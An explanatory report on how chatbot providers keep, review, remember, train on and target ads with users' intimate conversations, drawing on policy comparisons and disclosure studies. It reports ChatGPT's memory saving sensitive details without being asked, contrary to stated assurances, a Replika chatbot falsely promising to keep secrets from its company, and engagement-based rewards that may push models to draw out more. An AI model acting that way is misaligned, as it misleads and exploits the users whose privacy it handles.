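# Intimate chatbot conversations as company data: training, advertising and the incentive to draw out more

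## How a private conversation becomes company data

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The model usually runs on the servers of the company that offers the chatbot, called the provider, and not on the user's device. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are assistants, general-purpose chatbots that people use for anything from making spreadsheets to asking about symptoms. Companies also sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters to talk to.

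People tell chatbots about private matters such as their illnesses, debts, marriages and fears. A disclosure log is the stored record of such a conversation. The provider holds this record and can use it for much more than answering the user. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a legal study of five large services, found that all five train their models on consumers' chats by default.

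### From the keyboard to the server

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant at one in the morning. Her husband has slept in the spare room since March, she thinks he is seeing someone, she has started drinking to get to sleep, and she can't leave because she can't afford rent on her own. This section follows her message through the company's systems, using only kinds of processing that large providers publicly describe.

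When she presses send, her message goes to the provider's servers. Software there assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. According to *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of what chatbot sites expose to outsiders, the window combines the new message with the provider's standing instructions, the chat so far and any notes saved from earlier chats. The model then replies with some sympathy, a few lines on the cost of separating, and a question about how much she drinks. When she answers, the provider receives a fact she hadn't planned to give.

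Elicitation is anything a chatbot does that leads a person to reveal more than they otherwise would. The question about drinking is a mild example, and quite possibly a helpful one.

The provider saves both sides of the exchange so that she can reopen it later. Christakis lists other data saved with the text: uploaded files, device and account identifiers, the IP address, rough location, timestamps and the results of safety checks. Some platforms also generate a title that summarises what the user wrote (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Hers might be "Husband's affair and rent", which reveals a good deal even to someone who hasn't opened the chat.

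### Safety checks and human readers

Providers run conversations through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find abuse, threats or signs that somebody is in danger. The line about drinking might get a low score. If she later writes that she would rather not wake up, the score could be high enough for the system to pass the chat to a person. Christakis notes that most providers reserve the right to do this even when people have refused to let their chats be used for training, and they may also use the flagged chats to train the classifiers.

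People can read chats for other reasons too. OpenAI lists four: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing a fault, handling legal matters, and improving its models unless the user has opted out. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, its reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, wrong or harmful and then suggest a better one, which helps later models respond. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. The chats still contain the user's story, so a reviewer who happened to know the couple might recognise them from details such as the spare room and the month of March.

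### Memory

Memory is the facts and inferences about a user that a chatbot saves and reads in later conversations. After that night the saved note might be "marriage ending, drinks to sleep, short of money". The software inferred that the marriage was ending; she never wrote it. Two weeks later she asks for ideas for a cheap holiday. The note goes into the context window with her question, and the chatbot answers as if she will travel alone.

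ChatGPT remembers a person by adding a few lines of text about them to the model's input, without changing the model. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories, which the company stores separately from chats, from information that ChatGPT draws from past conversations as needed. Deleting a chat therefore does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

### Training on what people write and on how they react

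Training changes a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine which words it produces. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the basic form of training, in which the model predicts the missing word in a sentence and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make good predictions more likely. The program repeats this over millions of sentences. Training on chats means using stored conversations, or users' reactions in them, to make such adjustments.

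One way a company can use private conversations is to train its model on them. Her message, or a reviewer's improved answer to it, becomes an example for the model to learn from. This raises the worry that her words could reappear in somebody else's chat. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training text, but Christakis points to experiments in which researchers got commercial models to reproduce long stretches of novels, so some text can clearly be recovered. Those researchers often gave the model a known passage from the book and had it continue. A targeted attempt to recover her message would be much harder because nobody outside the company has its opening line. Training also couldn't make her story available to a stranger the next morning, since providers train in periodic runs.

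The other way is to train on how users react. This requires a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them according to its reward signals, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely. Correctness, safety and a user's thumbs-up can all count towards the rating.

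Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, show how a company can turn a reaction into a reward. They worked at Meta, and their list of usable signals includes whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the person comes back the following day. They settled on the heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages get one, too few to score every new answer directly, so the researchers trained a second model to estimate

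P(heart | conversation so far, answer),

the probability that a given answer, in a given conversation, will receive a heart. That second model learned from real exchanges, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The main model then wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, and the training program used the one with the best predicted score to update it. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety acted on the same model.

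Training on reactions also requires the stored conversation. A user's messages can teach the model how people talk about a failing marriage, while her heart reaction, or the extra hour she stayed up chatting, can teach it which kind of answer gets that response. If warm replies that end in a personal question get more hearts or lead to longer chats, training will make such replies more common, even if nobody at the company wanted more personal questions.

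### Advertisements

A provider chooses a contextual ad using only the current conversation. If a user asks what a one-bedroom flat costs and an ad for a removals firm appears under the answer, the ad can be purely contextual. A personalised ad draws partly on past conversations, memory or earlier behaviour. If the removals ad appears a week later under a soup recipe, the provider has used something from the earlier chat to choose it.

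Neither kind requires the advertiser to see what she wrote. In ChatGPT, where ads now appear for some users, OpenAI's own system matches ads to chats and the advertiser gets totals such as views and clicks, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. If she turns off personalisation, ads can still appear, but the system uses only the current thread and basics such as language and general location to choose them. That thread may be the one about her husband. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, and its examples include personal health, mental health and politics but not marriage.

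### Defaults, opt-outs and deletion

A default setting applies unless the user changes it. An opt-out rule lets the provider use a chat until the user objects, while an opt-in rule requires the provider to get permission first. The difference matters a lot late at night, when few people look for a privacy page.

An opt-out also covers less than it seems to. It normally applies to a single use, so refusing training doesn't affect the use of conversations for memory, safety checks or ads. OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* to leave new conversations out of training once a user has opted out, but this doesn't change a model already trained on the old ones. Users can also make an exception by accident. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up on a kind answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A temporary chat avoids more of these uses because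 it stays out of the history, memory and training, though OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

A provider can hold several copies of one message and keep each for a different length of time, known as its retention period. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account and removed identifying information, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Any memory saved from the chat may have to be deleted separately. If a reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat. Deleting a chat also does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it.

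### How a chat log differs from a search history

Search engines have stored people's worries for decades, but a chatbot conversation can also record how those worries are connected. On the same night, the woman might have searched for "signs husband cheating", "wine every night to sleep" and "average rent one bedroom". Anyone reading those three searches could guess most of the story, but they wouldn't know that she drinks because of the marriage and stays because of the rent.

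Chatbot prompts differ from search queries partly in length. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used conversations donated by 613 users of four assistants to compare people's prompts with the web searches the assistants made from them. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, while a typical human search query has two to four. Length is a crude measure of how much a prompt reveals about a person, since a long prompt may be a pasted spreadsheet with nothing personal in it.

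The meaning of a request is spread over the whole conversation. In the 8,133 conversations studied in *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), the user's last message contained only about a third of the vocabulary they had used, and in nearly half, part of the request appeared only in earlier turns. A provider that wants to know what a user is asking for therefore has a practical reason to keep the entire thread.

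A search engine returns links and the user leaves, whereas a chatbot answers in sentences, refers back to what the user said and often asks something in return. Christakis argues that this design encourages disclosures in a way that a search bar never did. This seems the most important difference here, because it means the provider's own product partly causes what ends up in the log.

Christakis goes further and calls the gap between chats and searches a difference in kind, but the evidence for that is more mixed. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT, Google Search and YouTube histories of 212 people in India and had a language model guess personal traits from each. The model guessed age, education and voting preference better from chats, but religion and income better from searches. They had first removed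 chat messages in which people described themselves outright, so an unedited log would presumably reveal more. Even so, a long search history can also expose sensitive traits.

Search and chatbots are also converging. Mohan (2026) reports in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that the average query in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, is three times as long as a traditional search query. In the summer of 2026, Google announced that it would train its AI systems by default on photos and other material people upload through Search, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*.

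### The two questions

Company documents only partly show what providers do with logs of users' disclosures, because a privacy policy mostly sets out what a company may do. Christakis read these documents closely but does not claim to have audited the systems themselves.

The second question is whether those uses lead chatbots to draw out more private details. A company could design its chatbot to do this if such details make ads or personalised answers more valuable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Axios that the more a system knows about a person, the easier it is to make escalating requests for private details seem natural. It could also happen unintentionally, if the reward used in training favours personal questions. OpenAI states that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

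Examples of chatbots asking intimate questions can't show that the use of the logs is responsible. The assistant that asked the woman how much she drinks may have asked what a good doctor would have. The evidence has to show that a chatbot asks more, or presses harder, than it would if its provider had nothing to gain from the answer.

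## What people tell chatbots and what the systems remember

Outsiders rarely see a provider's logs, so most of what researchers know about private disclosures comes from conversations that users made public or handed over. The results depend a good deal on who those users were and what the researchers counted as private.

### What people disclose to assistants

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) made an early count of personal identifiers and sensitive topics in chatbot conversations. It sampled 5,000 English conversations, no more than one per internet address, from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. WildChat users got free access to the models if they agreed to share their chats. The study used a commercial detector to find names, email addresses and other personal identifiers, and GPT-4 to label the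 sensitive topics.

The detector flagged something in over 70% of the queries. That figure overstates how much users revealed about themselves, because many of the names appeared in stories that users had asked for, and the detector sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. But almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive matters that such software isn't built to find, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. The question contains no name, but most people wouldn't want an employer to read it.

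People made many of the disclosures while asking for practical help rather than confiding in the chatbot. The detector found identifiers in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People who wanted help with a message often pasted in private emails and texts.

WildChat is an unusual sample, though. Users needed no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some went there to hide what they were doing, which would make erotic stories and attempts to get around the rules overrepresented. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) also reports that nearly 95% of WildChat users left only one conversation, so the collection can't show what somebody tells a chatbot over a year.

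Karnam and colleagues therefore collected whole chat histories. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 300 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and these users requested their data and donated it. Half of the donors lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Their 138,000 conversations run from December 2022 to January 2026. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance. By mid-2025 most donors had disclosed personal data, and the kinds of data had become more varied.

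In the same histories, ChatGPT led the conversation more often over time, and the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of its suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. This figure includes suggestions of every kind, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was steering people towards private matters.

Other studies produced very different percentages. Zaman and Garimella had a language model check 1,242,109 messages people had sent to ChatGPT, and it found personal information in 34.5%. People kept disclosing such information well after their first chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health data in 21.31%. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) found private disclosures in only 8% of 100,342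 chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Users had shared those chats through public links, which search engines then indexed.

These numbers aren't comparable enough to show a trend. Mireshghallah and colleagues put healthcare at 4.1% of their WildChat sample, about a fifth of Zaman and Hoque's figure. But Zaman and Hoque also counted remarks about diet, exercise and sleep, and their users live in countries where many people struggle to see or afford a doctor. Mollaeefar and colleagues left out religion, political opinion and sexual orientation because a reader often has to infer them. They call their 8% a lower bound, which seems reasonable because people had considered those chats fit to share.

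In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. The researchers suggest that users stop thinking about privacy as a conversation deepens. But many tasks may need personal details only at the end, such as when someone drafting a letter adds a name and address. The log alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and only the first would mean that a longer chat makes people more willing to disclose personal information.

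Donated histories have the opposite problem from WildChat, because someone with a shameful secret can decline to take part or delete the chat before exporting the file. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and about three quarters of Zaman and Hoque's users were under 35. These studies are good evidence that regular users disclose a lot, but they don't provide a disclosure rate for the average user.

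### What people tell companion chatbots

The evidence on companion chatbots is thinner and comes largely from users' own accounts. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 posts and 4,401 comments from the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. Posters described telling their Replikas about their mental health, sexual preferences and small daily events. Some considered themselves married to the chatbot. One told it every detail of daily life, which the app then wrote up in its diary, and another wanted to connect it to a calendar and a health app. Another poster had noticed that Replikas may ask for personal information and secrets, and thought this could create a kind of dependency.

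The researchers collected the posts in May 2024, and about half of the pool they sampled from were the most popular posts of 2023. Luka, the company behind Replika, restricted erotic roleplay in February 2023, which made many users furious. The sample therefore probably contains an unusual number of deeply attached and upset people. It gives examples of what some users confide, but we can't use it to estimate how many of Replika's users do so.

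### Why people confide in a machine

Ho and colleagues (2018) tested whether believing the listener is a machine matters. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but trained people held the conversations in both cases. Guo, He and Quan (2026) explain in *Before Bringing It Up* that emotional disclosure had comparable effects in both groups. Using human listeners ensured that neither group got worse replies than the other. But because the experiment tested only the effect of the belief, it can't show how much a real product, with its own patterns of questions and flattery, would get people to reveal.

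Croes and colleagues (2024), as cited by Mireshghallah and colleagues, found that conversations with a chatbot can contain as much self-disclosure as conversations between people, probably because the chatbot seems anonymous and doesn't judge. Perhaps the amounts are similar because people trust a chatbot less than a friend but have no reason to feel ashamed in front of it, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

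Users themselves give similar reasons. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who used companion chatbots, mainly Replika. One said it was easier to talk to Replika about problems because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Several also mentioned gossip. A friend might repeat a secret to other friends, but a companion chatbot doesn't know anyone the user knows.

Assistants can fill this role too. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student described typing long "brain dumps" into ChatGPT when overwhelmed, including fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. Chiu and Foote's participants were mostly more careful with assistants, which they used for tasks, and one compared ChatGPT to a very intelligent box.

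These explanations all concern how the chatbot appears to the user. People feel safe because it won't think less of them or tell anyone they know, but the provider still stores the conversation.

### The ChatGPT memory study

Real memory entries resemble the note about the woman who drinks to get to sleep. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the ACM Web Conference, includes one which records that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

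The researchers used the chat histories of 80 of Karnam and colleagues' donors, about a third of them in the United States and most of the others in Europe. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool named "bio", and the exported file contains a record of the call. The researchers found 2,050 of these entries in 1,058 conversations from 65 of the donors, and traced each entry to the message that triggered it.

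To find out who had initiated the entries, they searched the triggering messages for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages contained one. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% of entries without a detected request. A keyword search can miss requests phrased differently, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in languages other than English. However, Zaman and Hoque repeated the test on their own donors with keywords in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors. They also found that more than 95% of entries were unrequested, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the word list.

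OpenAI told users in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. It also said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless asked, but the memory entries seem to contradict this. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each entry with the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of entries as personal data and 7% as special category data, which covers health, sex life, beliefs and similar matters and has extra legal protection. About 54% of participants had at least one special category entry, and 35% had an entry about their health.

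GPT-4o's labels matched those of the human annotators only 74% of the time. If the labels are roughly right, about 143 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive. Users had asked for only 84 entries of any kind, so even if all 84 were sensitive, ChatGPT saved at least around 60 sensitive entries unprompted.

The study's most quoted finding is that 52% of entries contained psychological information. The researchers defined this broadly, as any reference to what a person wants, plans, feels, believes, perceives or knows, so an entry recording that someone hadn't known what a Gantt chart was also counted. A few entries did come close to clinical notes, such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Desires were by far the most common type, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries, while emotions appeared in 14%. Information about what people want would also interest advertisers.

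The entries were fairly accurate. GPT-4o judged that users had said 77% of them directly or in other words, that 14% followed logically from what users had said, and that 9% had weak support or none. Some of that 9% may rest on uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. The headline figure, that 84% of entries were grounded in what users had written, is less informative because it measures how far an entry's wording overlaps with the person's entire history, and a long history contains most ordinary words.

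Dash and colleagues also tested whether people need to reveal so much to get a useful answer. They trained models to rewrite messages without the personal details, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a question about strategies for quitting. ChatGPT's answers to the rewritten messages were about as useful in roughly nine cases out of ten. But they tested only 36 messages, and a general question about quitting is an easy case. The woman with the failing marriage would probably get worse advice if she left out the rent and the drinking.

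### From a passing remark to a profile

A memory entry is much shorter than the conversation it comes from, so it has to leave something out. When a user in Dash and colleagues' data asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This turned a request into a fact about the person, which hardly matters when the subject is music.

Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. They illustrate the problem with an invented user who mentions an age, an occupation and a cognitive symptom in one message. ChatGPT stores all three details in memory, but its visible reply gives no hint that it has kept anything. The memory leaves out context that would help a later reader judge how seriously to take the remark, such as that the person had slept badly that week. Like Dash and colleagues, Zaman and Hoque used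 a language model to label the entries, so the direction of this finding is more reliable than its exact size.

Earlier memory entries may also shape later ones. Dash and colleagues found that the wording of new entries overlapped more with a user's history when the comparison included older entries. They take this as a sign of influence, though comparing against more text would increase the overlap anyway.

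Both studies examined an older form of ChatGPT's memory, in which each entry was a separate note. Zaman and Hoque report that OpenAI announced a new design called Dreaming in 2026. It runs in the background, learns from many conversations and keeps an overall picture of the user up to date. This could correct some outdated notes, but it also makes it harder for users to see which remark led to which conclusion.

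### When an old disclosure comes back

Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days before. Another asked for something iced on a hot day and got a reminder not to have cold drinks. The same person complained of a fixed label: "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." Another user opened a new conversation to get away from a personal problem, but the chatbot brought the problem into an unrelated task.

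In most of these cases the companion remembered correctly but used the memory badly. The users did not want it to forget everything. One was pleased when a companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet, and others were irritated when they had to repeat themselves. One user wanted the chatbot to ask before using a memory, while others wanted a list they could inspect and correct. The interviews covered few people, most of them enthusiasts who used the apps for long romances or roleplay, so they can show what problems occur but not how common they are.

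The researchers then wrote instructions telling a model to check whether a memory is still true, permitted and useful before mentioning it. They tested the instructions on five models in 80 made-up situations. In one, a user who had been sleepless before an exam wanted to celebrate getting through it. Without the instructions, a model brought up the sleeplessness and the worries about failing again by suggesting that the user put these aside. Two other language models judged the replies, with no ratings from users, and preferred those written with the instructions by 15 and 23 percentage points overall.

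Memory can also lead people to disclose more. Several of Chiu and Foote's participants said that they felt heard when a companion recalled earlier chats, and that they then shared more than they had intended. These are a few people's explanations of their own behaviour, and they might have opened up over time even without it remembering.

### What users think happens to their words

According to *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), users commonly mistake a chatbot's memory for a temporary store of the current conversation, which can give them a false sense of security.

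Others understand the privacy risks but don't think about them at the time. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students everyday tasks, such as writing emails and summarising documents, in an imitation of ChatGPT. The students concentrated on the work and showed little concern for the personal details in it. In a session where a panel flagged such details before they sent a message, they protected more of them and made more use of the setting that keeps chats out of training. The details came with the tasks, so the study is better evidence about inattention than about people confiding their own secrets.

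Companion users often trust the chatbot but doubt the company. Chiu and Foote's participants gave false names and held back photos and social security numbers, but several considered plain text safe because they believed nobody could trace it to them. They were probably too optimistic, since Zaman and Garimella's model could guess some of a user's traits from edited chats.

The chatbot can add to users' confusion about who sees their conversations. One Replika user in Henriksen and colleagues' sample reported that during erotic roleplay the chatbot sometimes promised to disclose nothing to Luka, the company that makes Replika. The same user had become hesitant to discuss intimate topics at all.

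*Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) examined 2,909 Reddit posts about romantic chatbots and found much more worry. Posters compared their chats to diaries and complained that deletion didn't work. Many felt watched without distinguishing between training, profiling and safety checks. But the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "delete account", which skewed the sample toward worried people. By contrast, several of Chiu and Foote's interviewees worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it having too much of their data.

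## What company policies say about keeping chats and training on them

Users can look up what happens to their conversations in a provider's terms, but finding them takes patience because providers spread them across privacy policies, help pages and settings screens. Two studies have compared these terms across companies.

### Two comparisons of the terms

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, six American developers that by some estimates together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to see what else the company showed its users, which gave them 28 documents. They sorted the contents by hand into categories taken mainly from California's consumer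 privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. Their tables list a practice as "not specified" if a company's documents did not mention it or were ambiguous about it.

The researchers concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is direct for five of them. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may keep users' interactions to improve its AI models. Their table still lists Amazon as "not specified". They also contradict themselves on Google, listing an opt-out in the table but reporting no clear route to one in the text. These inconsistencies don't change the main finding, but a single table entry is weak evidence on its own.

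Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) and the Chinese service DeepSeek, using material collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. The study covers settings screens and on-screen warnings as well as policies, because people see these when deciding what to type. It leaves out Meta AI and Copilot because they are built into other products, and also excludes business accounts, voice conversations and users under 18.

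According to the study's summary, every major provider trains on chats by default, but the study's table is less definite about DeepSeek. DeepSeek's policy permits training on conversations and mentions a right to refuse. However, Christakis found no clear statement of whether training is on by default or where users can change the setting.

Christakis also asked the five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas might leak to other users. All of them first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training, using private chats and replacing real details with placeholders. As Christakis points out, chatbots are unreliable sources on how their providers handle data, so the answers show only what a worried user would read.

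### Permission and practice

Both studies describe what companies allow themselves to do. A company whose policy is that it "may" train on chats could be training on all of them or on a tiny sample. King and colleagues assume that a company trains on whatever it hasn't explicitly ruled out. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but we can't use it to estimate how many private conversations end up in training data.

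A company's conduct can also be worse than its documents suggest. For example, Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saved sensitive details without being asked to, despite OpenAI's assurances. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Ask, Policies Miss*, collected 4,994 privacy concerns from Reddit discussions of five providers. Some users reported systems that didn't behave as the policies promised. Nobody has checked those reports against the systems, so they are better treated as leads than as findings.

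Liu and colleagues also compared the concerns with the providers' policies and found 3,137 gaps. About half arose because the policy was vague or didn't cover the matter. The rest came from users' distrust or lack of awareness, which better drafting alone wouldn't fix.

The policies are long and hard to read. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies from providers in five countries. These policies were about 54% longer than those for traditional software and required a college reading level. King and colleagues had to read six documents for ChatGPT alone.

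### The terms of seven services

The table gives the terms of each service, with a date where the source has one. The ChatGPT row combines OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* with two other OpenAI help pages. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* is the main source for the Claude row. The rows for Meta AI and Copilot date from May 2025 and are the most likely to be out of date. The Replika row comes from *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of romantic chatbots.

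Character.AI is missing here because none of the three studies covers it. King and colleagues excluded it, along with other firms whose staff had in effect been acquired by a larger company.

| Service | Training by default | How to refuse | How long the provider keeps chats | Who may read them | Sensitive details | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On for personal accounts | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone"; history stays | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Authorised staff and contractors | Reduces personal information before training; asks users not to enter anything they wouldn't want reviewed | OpenAI, undated help pages |
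| Claude | On unless the user turns it off | Turn off the model-improvement setting; history stays | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years for training if allowed; 2 years if flagged | Reviewers, after Anthropic unlinks the chat from the user's ID | Filters or obscures sensitive data | Anthropic, undated help page; Christakis, February 2026 |
| Gemini | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity"; new chats no longer stay in the history | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years if reviewed | Google's reviewers and outside contractors | Warns against entering confidential information; Memory may use sensitive details | Google, August 2026 |
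| Meta AI | On | No clear route | As long as Meta needs them | Policy unclear; contractors have described reading chats | No stated exclusion from training | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Copilot | On | Opt-out available | Not indefinitely | Policy unclear | Removes names, contact details and sensitive data before training | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Grok | On | Settings on X or grok.com | About 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Authorised staff | No special category for intimate chats | Christakis, February 2026; Zhan and colleagues, late 2025 |
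| Replika | Permitted by the policy | None offered | Differs by type of data | Authorised staff | No special category for intimate chats | Zhan and colleagues, late 2025 |

Some companies also train on material from outside the chat. King and colleagues found in the 2025 policies that Meta used posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not private messages, and that Microsoft used data from Bing, MSN and people's interactions with ads. Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they might train on files users upload with their prompts, which could include a hospital letter or a bank statement. Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files.

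Gemini can now import chats from other companies' assistants, and Google treats the imported chats as part of the user's Gemini activity. If someone imports their ChatGPT history, Google's terms apply to it, including those on training.

### What remains after opting out

ChatGPT users who opt out of training keep their chat history and face no other apparent restrictions. In Gemini, a single setting, Keep Activity, both saves chats and lets Google train on them, so somebody who has spent weeks discussing an illness can't keep the thread in their history while withholding it from training. Turning the setting off also disables some connected apps. Christakis calls this choice a structural dilemma, but it seems avoidable, since OpenAI and Anthropic let users save their chats without allowing training on them.

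When Gemini's Keep Activity setting is off, Google still uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. The company also says Gemini's settings don't control how it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

If a user who has opted out of training clicks a feedback button, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Christakis found the same rule at xAI, which put the warning on a help page but not on the opt-out screen.

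Under a similar policy, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of a user's chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, if the user sends feedback with Keep Activity off. Someone reporting one cruel or mistaken reply could therefore hand over a whole day's conversation. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google can keep it for up to three years and use it to develop its machine-learning technology.

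Companies have a reasonable case for reading the exchange a user rates, because an engineer can learn little from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer and, often, the messages before it. But that doesn't justify treating the click as permission to train on everything, especially when the person has already refused. Christakis recommends that feedback not override an opt-out, or at least that a notice appear before it does.

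Anthropic makes the usual exception for flagged conversations, which it may use to train its detection models even if the user has opted out, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI says that during sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity, it may train on a personal account's chats even with the training setting off. This matters less for private disclosures, because few people confide in a chatbot during security research, but it shows that a provider can narrow an opt-out after people have made their choice.

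### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they had opted in or submitted feedback, which had been a selling point for people who cared about privacy. In August 2025 it announced that it would start to train on chats from its free and paid consumer plans unless the user opted out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services.

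Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) instead presents the change as giving users a choice. New users could state a preference when they signed up, and existing users saw a pop-up. The original deadline was 28 September, but Anthropic moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

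Both descriptions are partly right. Every active user had to deal with the question, which is more than most providers have required. But Christakis notes that people who accepted the new terms without turning the setting off had agreed to training. If someone clicked through the pop-up to get back to work, their chats would have ended up in the training data.

The same choice determines how long Anthropic may store the data. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the chats for up to five years, instead of the previous 30 days. These limits apply to storage on Anthropic's own systems, and a user who refuses training can still open a chat from last year. Under the current terms, Anthropic removes a deleted chat from its back-end storage within 30 days. The five-year limit applies to copies in the systems that prepare training data, and Anthropic keeps these copies in what it calls a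 de-identified format.

Anthropic won't use a deleted chat to train future models, and turning off the training setting also withdraws older stored chats from future training. Neither step affects a training run already under way. OpenAI's promise covers only new conversations.

The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed. If a woman wrote to Claude about her divorce in 2024 and returned to the thread two years later to ask about a form, her current training setting would apply to the earlier conversation too.

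Anthropic says that keeping data for five years better supports model development and safety work. This is a plausible reason for keeping some data longer, since building a model takes time. It is less clear why users who allow training should also have to allow such long storage. Christakis objects that someone may be willing to allow training but not the longer storage, and recommends that providers separate the two permissions.

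### Human readers and the copies they leave behind

All five services in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read chats. They rarely explain what would cause someone to read a particular conversation, and users generally can't find out whether anyone has read theirs. Google was the most direct, warning users in bold not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

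Christakis praises that warning but doubts that it is enough. A task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, examined ChatGPT in 2024 and concluded that a company can't pass its legal duties to users by making them responsible for what they type. Gemini also answers intimate questions warmly and at length, which encourages the sharing that the warning discourages, and a sentence on a privacy page is unlikely to outweigh that.

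Steps providers take to protect users' privacy from reviewers can make chats harder to delete. The copies Google sends to outside reviewers remain after the user deletes the original chats because Google no longer connects those copies with the user's account. The copies still include details such as the user's language, device type and location. OpenAI similarly makes an exception to deletion for chats it has already de-identified.

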